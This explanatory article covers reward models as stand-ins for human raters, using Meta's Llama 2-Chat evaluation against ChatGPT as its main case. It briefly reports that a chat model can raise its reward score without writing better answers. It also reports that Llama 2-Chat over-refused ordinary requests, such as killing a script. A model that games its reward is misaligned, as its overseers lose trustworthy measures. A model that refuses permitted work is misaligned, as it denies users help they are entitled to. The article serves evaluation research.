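# Reward models as a substitute for human evaluation of chat models, and their bias toward the models they were built for

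## What is a reward model, and why use one in place of human raters?

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number estimating how good people would find the answer. Developers build reward models to train chat models. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also use the scores to compare two versions of a chat model without human raters. They run both versions on the same prompts, score every answer and keep the version that scores better, as Meta did in 2023 while developing Llama 2-Chat. This is cheap but a little suspect, because training has been pushing up the same score that developers use to choose between the versions.

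### How the training works

Reward models for chat grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models that summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats that version as canonical.

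A chat model starts as a base model, a network that has learned from web text to predict the next word. If you ask a base model for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers until it answers questions instead of extending them. The early recipe used about 10,000 of these pairs.

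Next, the fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than grades. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal drafts that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Comparing two drafts took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring one draft on an expert checklist took 4.73. The comparisons also matched the intended order more often, 66.9% of the time against 54.2%. But the lawyers may have been judging partly by length, since the better drafts tended to be longer and the team estimated that about two-thirds of the preference for them was associated with length.

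Developers train the reward model on these pairs. They usually initialize it from the same fine-tuned model that generated the answers, so the reward model and the chat model tend to share a base model.

In the last stage the chat model, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy toward what scored well. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy this reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

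R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the fine-tuned starting model gave it. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 0.05. With that value, an answer that the policy has made a thousand times as likely as it was under the starting model loses about 0.35 points of reward.

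The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Stiennon and colleagues penalise it to discourage the policy from producing only one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason also matters for evaluation, because a reward model learns from labels for a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable the further a policy's answers fall outside that range.

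A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt. Others have used as many as 1,024.

Current pipelines are longer than the 2022 recipe. Lambert describes leading developers running many rounds of training, much of it on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers still use preference-trained reward models for qualities that no program can check.

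### From pairs to a single score

The usual bridge between choices and scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

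The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of half a point gives about 62%, and a gap of 3 points gives about 95%.

Training runs this formula backwards. The raters' choices are known, and the scores have to be found that make those choices likely. For each pair, the algorithm computes a ranking loss:

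loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 1 point lower, it is 1.31. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over tens of thousands of pairs.

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers but can score a single answer, because the network processes each answer separately, together with its prompt. Developers add a small output layer, called a scalar head, that converts the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. Only the training loss compares the two answers' scores, and it is not needed after training.

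The drawback of this method is that the scores have no fixed zero. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Developers choose a zero by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. If one reward model gives an answer a 2 and another model gives a different answer a 5, we therefore can't tell which answer is better. The offset can even vary between prompts within one reward model, because the two answers in a training pair always share a prompt. An answer about cooking that scores 3 is not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1.

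The size of the gaps between scores can also differ from one reward model to another. Noisy labels produce smaller gaps than consistent ones. Some developers also widen the gaps on purpose. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside σ, which trained the reward model to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one when raters had a stronger preference. Reading a gap of 1 as "73% of people prefer this answer" is safe only after somebody has checked the reward model's implied percentages against real choices.

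### From scores to a win rate

Developers usually report model comparisons as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers one model's answer to the other's. Reports have to state how they treat ties; a common rule, which Yang and colleagues follow, counts a tie as half a win. In the summarisation work, people preferred the output of a small model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training.

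Many teams measure every version of a model against one fixed opponent, which makes results comparable from week to week. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared models with OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 instructions, using prompted language models as judges. Training with PPO against a reward model raised their own model's win rate from 44% to 55%, but we can't tell from these figures how often the trained version would beat the untrained one head to head.

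To compare two versions of a chat model with a reward model, the developer fixes a set of prompts, collects one answer per prompt from each version, scores all the answers, and counts how often the new version scores higher. The same reward model scores both answers to each prompt, so the arbitrary offsets in their scores cancel. The invented scores below show the arithmetic and a way it can mislead.

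| Prompt | New version | Old version | Gap | Implied chance that a rater prefers the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 57% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | −2.0 | 12% |

The new version scores higher on three of the four prompts, a win rate of 75%. But its average score is a quarter of a point lower, and the mean implied chance that a rater prefers it is only 47%, so a panel of raters would be expected to lean slightly toward the old version. The win rate ignores the size of each gap, so it counts three near-ties as clear wins. Whether the reward model favours the new version therefore depends on how the eight scores are summarised.

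### Reward models and LLM judges

The other common automatic evaluator is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In a typical setup, the judge is given the user's question and two answers, and it outputs a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Developers can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing a reward model's criteria requires collecting new labels and retraining. When an LLM judge compares two answers, the order in which they appear can affect its verdict. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect its scores.

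The two kinds overlap. LLM judges can grade single answers and supply the reward in training, and developers use their verdicts as cheap labels for training reward models. Neither kind is clearly the better evaluator. Malik and colleagues ranked both on picking the best of four answers, mostly on tasks with a right answer. A specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters came first at 84.1%, ahead of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%.

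### What human comparisons cost

One reason to automate evaluation is that training produces so many models to compare. Every choice of data, learning rate or stopping point produces another candidate, and a round of training can easily produce dozens. For *RewardBench 2* alone, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, then ran PPO with 17 reward models under various settings and kept the best intermediate version from each.

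A team testing 30 versions of a chat model on 1,000 prompts needs 30,000 comparisons to measure each version against one fixed opponent. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of one from a strong language model at under a cent. The team would therefore pay at least $30,000 for human raters or less than $300 for an LLM judge, and would have to pay again in the next round. Comparing every version with every other would take 435,000 comparisons. A scalar reward model would still need only 30,000 scores, one per answer, because the team can compare any two answers to the same prompt by subtracting their scores.

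Other estimates also show that automated evaluation costs less than human evaluation, though they vary in quality. In 2023 Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated preferences, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers would have cost. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough ranges from the literature: $1,000 or more and several days for people to evaluate 1,000 items, compared with $10 to $50 and a few hours for an LLM judge.

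The widest gap in cost and time between human and model judges comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its test of LLM judges requires 19,500 judgements, which a cheap commercial model can make in under an hour for less than $7. The paper estimates that people would need about $82,000 and 100 days. This estimate is projected from published rates per word fragment, and the 100 days assume one person reading around the clock. Twenty raters working eight-hour days would finish in about three working weeks, which is still far too slow for a team that wants to choose a model version and resume training the next day.

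The cost difference between human raters and a reward model is larger when the raters are experts. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them, which makes a two-minute comparison worth roughly $4 or $33.

Another advantage for a team that already does RLHF is that it already has a reward model. The summarisation project used thousands of labeller hours to produce the training data for its reward model, but once that work is done, scoring another batch of answers takes only computing time. The reward model also reflects the team's own labelling instructions, which an outside judge would have to be given in a prompt.

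Human and automatic judgements differ in their errors as well as their price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while machine-made preference data has low noise and high bias. More judgements average out noise, so replacing 500 human comparisons with 50,000 automatic ones gives a much steadier win rate. But if the evaluator is biased toward one of the versions being compared, adding more prompts won't remove that bias from the result.

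## How did Meta judge Llama 2-Chat, and what changed when GPT-4 was the judge?

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of downloadable chat models built to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Meta used reward models to choose between versions during training, then used the same reward models to compare those versions with ChatGPT. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Llama 2* that this comparison could favour their own model, so they repeated it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge. GPT-4 also preferred Llama 2-Chat, but by a smaller margin than the reward models had. Human raters, who saw different prompts and answered a different question, rated the two models almost equal.

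### Two reward models built from the chat model

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of Llama 2-Chat and picked the better one. They also marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Over 14 weekly batches they made about 1.4 million comparisons. Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, later recalled that the annotation budget was in the millions of dollars.

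Some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about safety, and the two can conflict. Clear instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked but unsafe. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each quality. During PPO, Meta used the safety model's score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any answer that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness model's score for everything else. On Meta's safety test set, that threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

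Both reward models started as saved copies of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the model it scored, because one with less knowledge may give a high score to a fluent but made-up answer. The drawback is that if the chat model has learned something false, a reward model built from it has probably learned it too.

Meta also trained the reward models mostly on Llama 2-Chat's own answers. It mixed in public preference datasets, but Touvron and colleagues say the aim was to learn what people prefer among Llama 2-Chat's outputs, "rather than any model outputs". That aim is right for training Llama 2-Chat, but it makes the reward models less suited to comparing it with ChatGPT, because half the answers then come from a model that tends to answer differently.

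### How Meta chose between versions

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF, named V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which runs best-of-N sampling on the largest model and then fine-tunes on the highest-scoring answers. Meta then added PPO. With either method, the reward models determined which answers the chat model learned to imitate or produce more often.

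Each round produced several variants. To save money and time, Meta first compared them by their scores from the latest reward models, and human raters assessed only the major versions. Touvron and colleagues knew that a chat model could learn to raise its reward score without writing better answers. They cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. As a safeguard, the team also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. If the main score had kept rising while the general one stalled, they would have had a warning.

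Touvron and colleagues saw no such divergence. They guessed that frequent updates had helped, since each new version of the chat model gave annotators fresh answers to compare, which kept the reward models trained on the kind of answers they had to score. This is plausible, but the general reward model may have been a weak safeguard. Touvron and colleagues give no accuracy figure for it, and two publicly available reward models that they tested picked the answer Meta's annotators preferred only 53.8% and 52.8% of the time on helpfulness. Meta's main reward models were also trained partly on public data, so the general model was not a fully independent check.

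For the last check, Meta had human annotators compare answers from the new version and the previous one during the next round of annotation. Meta added their choices to the training data for the next reward model, and also used them to measure how often people preferred the new version, on new prompts and at no extra cost. Scialom told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that Meta was still calculating win rates this way for Llama 3, alongside using reward models, LLM judges and separate human evaluations.

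Meta also found, by reading the answers, that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, even though the models were improving overall. An average score over a broad set of prompts can easily rise while one narrow skill gets worse. Meta had trained V3 only on answers sampled from V2, and it fixed the problem by training later versions on the best answers from all earlier versions.

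A reward model biased toward Llama 2-Chat's style distorts comparisons between two Llama 2-Chat answers only a little, because it raises both scores by roughly the same amount, but it distorts comparisons with ChatGPT's answers much more. Meta's checks on successive versions of Llama 2-Chat are therefore weak evidence about whether its reward models were biased against a competitor.

### How well the reward models predicted human judgements

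Meta compared its reward models with human judgments in two ways. In one test, three annotators rated the quality of each answer on a 7-point scale, and Meta plotted the average reward score at each rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. Scores rose with ratings, and Touvron and colleagues concluded that the reward models were well calibrated overall. Nathan Lambert, who reviewed the release in Interconnects (*Llama 2*), was impressed by the plot's straight line but noted that the error bars were substantial.

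This test shows that answers people rate highly get higher scores on average. A stronger test would check the percentages that the Bradley–Terry formula implies, such as whether 73% of people prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher. The plot also doesn't separate answers by the model that wrote them, so we can't tell from it whether a ChatGPT answer and a Llama 2-Chat answer with the same human rating get the same score. Meta had reason to be careful about the percentages, because the margin it added to the training loss pushed scores toward two extremes. Touvron and colleagues suggested more work on calibration.

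The other test measured pairwise accuracy. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch and counted how often each evaluator picked the answer the annotator had preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on Meta's safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
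| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Open Assistant reward model | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| SteamSHP-XL reward model | 52.8% | 43.8% |

Many of the pairs were close, which helps explain the helpfulness reward model's accuracy of only 63.2%. When annotators had called the chosen answer significantly better, the model agreed with them 80.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for pairs with a negligible difference. Across the same categories, the safety reward model's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 55.3% on its own test set. Close pairs also became more common as Llama 2-Chat improved, because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers.

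Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the model, which is reasonable for training. Choosing between two similar variants late in a project is harder, because the reward model will do only slightly better than chance on many of the comparisons. Testing on many prompts can still reveal a small real difference, provided that the errors don't favour one variant.

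GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in this test because Meta only told it to choose the best answer between A and B. Meta's reward models were trained on a very large number of comparisons made under Meta's guidelines, and the test labels came from the same source. GPT-4's lower accuracy means it was worse at predicting the choices of Meta's annotators, whose preferences may differ somewhat from those of other users.

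Still, Meta turned to GPT-4 for the fairer comparison after finding it less accurate. The choice makes sense, because a more accurate judge can still favor one model. As a hypothetical example, suppose that Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT each give the better answer on half the prompts. One judge picks Llama 2-Chat's answer on 80% of the prompts where it is better, but picks ChatGPT's on only 46% of the prompts where that is better. This judge is right 63% of the time, but it gives Llama 2-Chat a win rate of 67%. Another judge is right only 58.6% of the time, whichever model has the better answer, and gives the correct win rate of 50%. Meta therefore could not use pairwise accuracy to settle which judge to trust.

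### Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT under each judge

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. It plotted each version of Llama 2-Chat, from the first supervised models to the last RLHF ones, by its win rates on safety and helpfulness. It did this twice, once with its own reward models as judges and once with GPT-4.

According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on more than half the prompts for both helpfulness and harmlessness after RLHF-V3. Touvron and colleagues wrote that these results could "arguably" favour Llama 2-Chat, and that GPT-4 should be more neutral. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller, as they had expected, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

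Meta randomly swapped the order of the two answers in GPT-4's prompt so that a preference for the first or second position wouldn't consistently help one model. When summarising GPT-4's verdicts, Meta dropped ties and divided wins by wins plus losses. With 584 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or slightly more without ties, so chance in the selection of prompts doesn't explain a lead of this size.

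Bias in the reward models is one likely explanation for the smaller lead under GPT-4, given how Meta built them. But random errors in judging would also shrink a lead. If Llama 2-Chat had the better answer on 70% of prompts, an unbiased judge that was right 58.6% of the time would report a win rate of only 53%. GPT-4 might also have favoured answers in the style of ChatGPT, which comes from the same developer. And GPT-4 compared the answers side by side, without having learned Meta's guidelines, while the reward models scored each answer alone. The drop is evidence that the choice of judge mattered, but it doesn't measure the size of the reward models' bias.

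### What human raters preferred

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,917 single-turn prompts and 2,256 longer conversations. Three human raters saw each pair of answers, randomly labelled Model A and Model B. They judged which was better, defined as "helpful while also being safe and honest", on a 7-point scale from A much better to B much better, with "about the same" in the middle.

Meta tried to keep the conversations from favouring either model. Annotators created some by talking to ChatGPT and some by talking to Llama 2-Chat. In others, they alternated between the two models or continued with whichever had given the better answer at each turn. Lambert was especially pleased with this approach, because a conversation full of one model's writing could give that model an advantage in the final answer.

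The largest Llama 2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Its win rate is about 52% if we count each tie as half a win, or about 53% if we drop ties, as Meta did when GPT-4 was the judge. Touvron and colleagues put the 95% confidence intervals of the human evaluation at between 1% and 2%, so the model's lead over an even split is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. Their description of it as "competitive with ChatGPT" seems fair.

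The raters often disagreed. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance and gives partial credit when two ratings are close on the scale, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models the raters were comparing, and it was toward the bottom of that range for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT. In the separate safety evaluation, agreement on Llama 2-Chat's answers averaged 0.92.

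Low agreement is expected when two models are about equally good, but it makes a narrow lead hard to interpret. Lambert recommended putting even larger error bars on near-ties. Random disagreement also pulls a win rate toward 50%, as it does with a machine judge. Meta had earlier tried five raters per comparison instead of three and found no significant change in the results or in agreement between raters.

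The choice of system prompt, the standing instructions that chat developers often place before the user's first message, affected the results more than the confidence intervals suggest. ChatGPT didn't come with one, so Meta gave it Llama 2-Chat's, an instruction to give helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. Meta used the version less favourable to its own model as the main result.

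Results also varied by type of prompt, with Llama 2-Chat doing better on factual questions and ChatGPT doing better on language assistance. But Touvron and colleagues found that on some factual questions, both answers were correct and the annotators had preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. A win on a factual question in this evaluation therefore doesn't always mean that the other model got a fact wrong.

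### Why the three results can't be subtracted

The evaluations by the reward models, GPT-4 and the human raters differ too much for the gaps between their win rates to be treated as bias.

| Judge | Prompts | What the result covers | Treatment of ties | Llama 2-Chat's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 safety, 584 helpfulness | Safety and helpfulness separately | Exact ties are rare with scalar scores | Above 50% on both after V3 |
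| GPT-4 | The same 2,170 | Safety and helpfulness separately | Dropped | Above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | 4,173 helpfulness prompts | One overall choice | Reported separately | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Treating ties differently can by itself produce a large false gap. GPT-4's 60% excludes ties, while the human raters' 36% includes them. Without ties, the human figure rises to 53%, and the gap falls from 24 points to about 7. The remaining gap could come from differences in the judges, the prompts or the question asked. The human raters had to weigh helpfulness, safety and honesty in one choice, while Meta reported GPT-4's verdicts for safety and helpfulness separately.

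For safety, there is no human win rate to compare with. Raters graded answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts on a 5-point scale, and Meta reported how often each model broke the safety rules. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than the other models'. But Touvron and colleagues cautioned that the content standards were likely to be biased toward Llama 2-Chat. Meta had trained the model to follow the company's own idea of a safe answer and then asked raters to apply similar standards. Using human raters instead of a reward model doesn't remove a developer's influence if the developer also writes the raters' instructions.

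The drop from the reward models' results to GPT-4's is the most informative of the differences because both judged the same prompts. To isolate the effect of the judge, Meta would have needed to give human raters the same answers, question and rule for ties.

### Results outside Meta

Some later evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors with no stake in Llama 2-Chat write their own prompts and vote on answers from two models, whose names they learn only afterwards. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site picks the models, so visitors can't vote for a favourite by name. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported a rating of 1069 for the largest Llama 2-Chat model, based on 8,659 votes. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Meta had used as ChatGPT, were rated 1112 and 1106.

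On the site's Elo scale, those gaps imply that Llama 2-Chat would win about 44% or 45% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, which is below the 52% from Meta's raters. The votes suggest that Llama 2-Chat's slight lead over ChatGPT in Meta's evaluation did not carry over to these visitors' prompts. They don't show that Meta's evaluation was wrong, because the visitors chose different prompts and the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo don't exactly match the one Meta tested.

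The choice of prompts still mattered when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2-Chat on Meta's prompts, but it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a higher grade on MT-Bench, LMSYS's benchmark of difficult multi-turn questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), and the largest Llama 2-Chat model scored 6.86 in a copy of the table from that November, *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023). The format differed too, since MT-Bench reports a grade for each model instead of a win rate.

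In Super Data Science's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), an interview recorded a few weeks after the release, Scialom said users mainly complained that the model was too cautious and bad at code. It might refuse to "kill" a script, for example, because killing is wrong. Scialom said the model was better without its system prompt, which Meta had used throughout the human evaluation. Meta had also left coding prompts out of that evaluation, so its raters could not notice the model's weakness at code.

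## How closely do reward scores track human preferences?

Reward models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other when the answers are similar to the models' training data. They still make many mistakes, but mistakes that affect two chat models equally do little harm to a comparison between them. Most published tests measure how often a reward model is wrong, and few check whether its mistakes favour one chat model over another.

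### Agreement with individual people

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI produced some of the best early evidence in 2020. They trained their reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters picked the same summary as a labeler 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). ROUGE, an older metric that measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, matched labelers' choices 55.2% of the time.

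The reward model agreed with individual labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). These rates understate how well it tracks majority preference, because one person's choice is an unreliable guide to what most people prefer. As a rough model, suppose that each labeler picks the majority's favourite with the same probability on every pair. That probability has to be about 79% for two labelers to agree 66.9% of the time. An evaluator that always picked the majority's favourite would then match a single labeler on only 79% of pairs, and the reward model's 66.5% would mean that it picks the majority's favourite about 78% of the time. Consistent with this estimate, the reward model matched the combined vote of at least three labelers 80% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. It was therefore about as good at identifying the majority's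 preference as one extra labeler.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether agreement fell as the summaries improved. The figures below show how often each evaluator agreed with a labeler on pairs of Reddit summaries, first from a model with only supervised training and then from one trained with RLHF.

| Evaluator | Supervised model's summaries | RLHF model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
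| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE did no better than chance on the RLHF model's summaries. The larger reward model also became less accurate, but so did the labelers, and the 2-point gap between them is well within the margin of error.

The team took both summaries in each of these pairs from the same model so that differences in quality between models wouldn't affect the agreement rates. This also means the test can't reveal a bias toward one model's answers.

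The reward models were also sensitive to small changes in meaning. When labelers made minor improvements to a summary, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The smaller model, however, usually scored summaries of embarrassing stories higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, probably because so many of the Reddit posts in its training data ask for advice.

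### Whether the implied percentages are right

A reward model can score the answer people prefer higher fairly often and still misestimate how strongly they prefer it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped held-out pairs of answers by the gap between their reward scores, and compared how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring answer with the percentage that the Bradley–Terry formula implies for that gap.

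Scores from reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons very closely predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the scores implied. When scores are this well calibrated, a developer can estimate a win rate by averaging the preference percentages they imply.

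These curves exclude comparisons in which the crowdworker had only the weakest level of preference, so the percentages apply to pairs with a fairly clear winner. Bai and colleagues also cautioned that the calibration holds for answers like those in the training data, and they found serious failures when RLHF pushed scores much higher.

Accuracy also fell when both answers were good. Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and the higher they set it, the less accurate the reward model was on the remaining pairs. Their reasons were that good answers may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few excellent ones, and that two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The first two are weaknesses, but the third isn't, because even a perfectly calibrated reward model is often wrong about pairs with similar scores.

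The human labels were noisy here too. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of about 320 pairs, and the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

On a separate set of examples written by Anthropic's researchers, the reward model scored three polished but misleading answers much higher than honest admissions of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. The reward model scored an explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270, when it is 538, above an answer that apologised for not knowing and suggested Google. Bai and colleagues suspected that the reward model misjudged these human-written answers because it had been trained only on answers written by models.

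### Tests with a right answer

RewardBench 2 avoids human disagreement by mostly using questions on which one answer is objectively better. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

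In five of the areas, the reward model scores four answers and must score the only good one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. How good answers are identified varies by area. For example, a program checks instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", while two language models have to agree on whether an answer is factually accurate. In the sixth area, prompts have several right answers, as when one asks for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green.

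The winning reward model averaged 84.1%, but its scores varied widely between areas. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions. It scored 77.6% on mathematics, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 89.8%, although Gemini had a lower overall average.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one chat model to each prompt, using prompts from seven other benchmarks. The linear correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark identifies reward models that can pick the best of several answers from one chat model. The experiment didn't test whether it also identifies those that can compare answers from different chat models.

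The benchmark was less useful for predicting training results. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in PPO, the benchmark could identify the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce similarly good chat models.

### Tests against public votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared answers from 20 well-known chat models. Leaving out ties, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the visitors' choice 66.6% of the time, and most other reward models scored between 57% and 65%. GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, scored 67.7%.

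The team also tested whether more accurate reward models produced better chat models when used for training. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta, with a method called direct preference optimisation. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena anonymously for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The best of the nine was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, but four were rated slightly below the original.

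Accuracy on the earlier votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, however, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chat models barely predicted the results of training. One likely reason is that the reward models only had to compare answers from one chat model during this training. Developers should therefore use different evidence when choosing a reward model for training than when choosing a judge to rank finished models.

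In more recent comparisons, reward models and LLM judges each have strengths on particular tasks:

- **Difficult questions with right answers.** Tan (2025), in *JudgeBench*, found that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Evaluators have since improved. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a comparison of sixteen LLM judges and reward models with Jev, a newer type of evaluator called a decision model, which scored 78.6% on the same benchmark.
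- **Choosing among finished answers.** Zhou (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found LLM judges competitive with ordinary reward models. They were consistently worse than process reward models, which score individual steps of a solution, at guiding a model as it built an answer step by step.
- **Specialised tasks.** *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which predicts people's preferences between websites, notes that a reward model with enough training data from the task can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf LLM judge, and cheaper to run.

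*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong evaluators, including a leading Skywork reward model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several biases.

### Why random errors matter less than they seem to

An evaluator that is wrong on more than a third of prompts can still identify the better of two models. Suppose that people prefer model A's answer to model B's on a share p of prompts, and that a judge reverses the human verdict with probability e, whichever model wrote the preferred answer. The judge picks A when A deserves to win and the judge is right, or when B deserves to win and the judge is wrong:

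observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a reward model has an error rate of 0.37, about that of Meta's helpfulness reward model on its annotators' choices, and model A's true win rate is 0.60, then A's observed win rate is 0.37 + 0.26 × 0.60, or 52.6%. The errors shrink A's lead over an even split from 10 percentage points to 2.6. With enough prompts, the better model will still come out ahead at any error rate below 50%.

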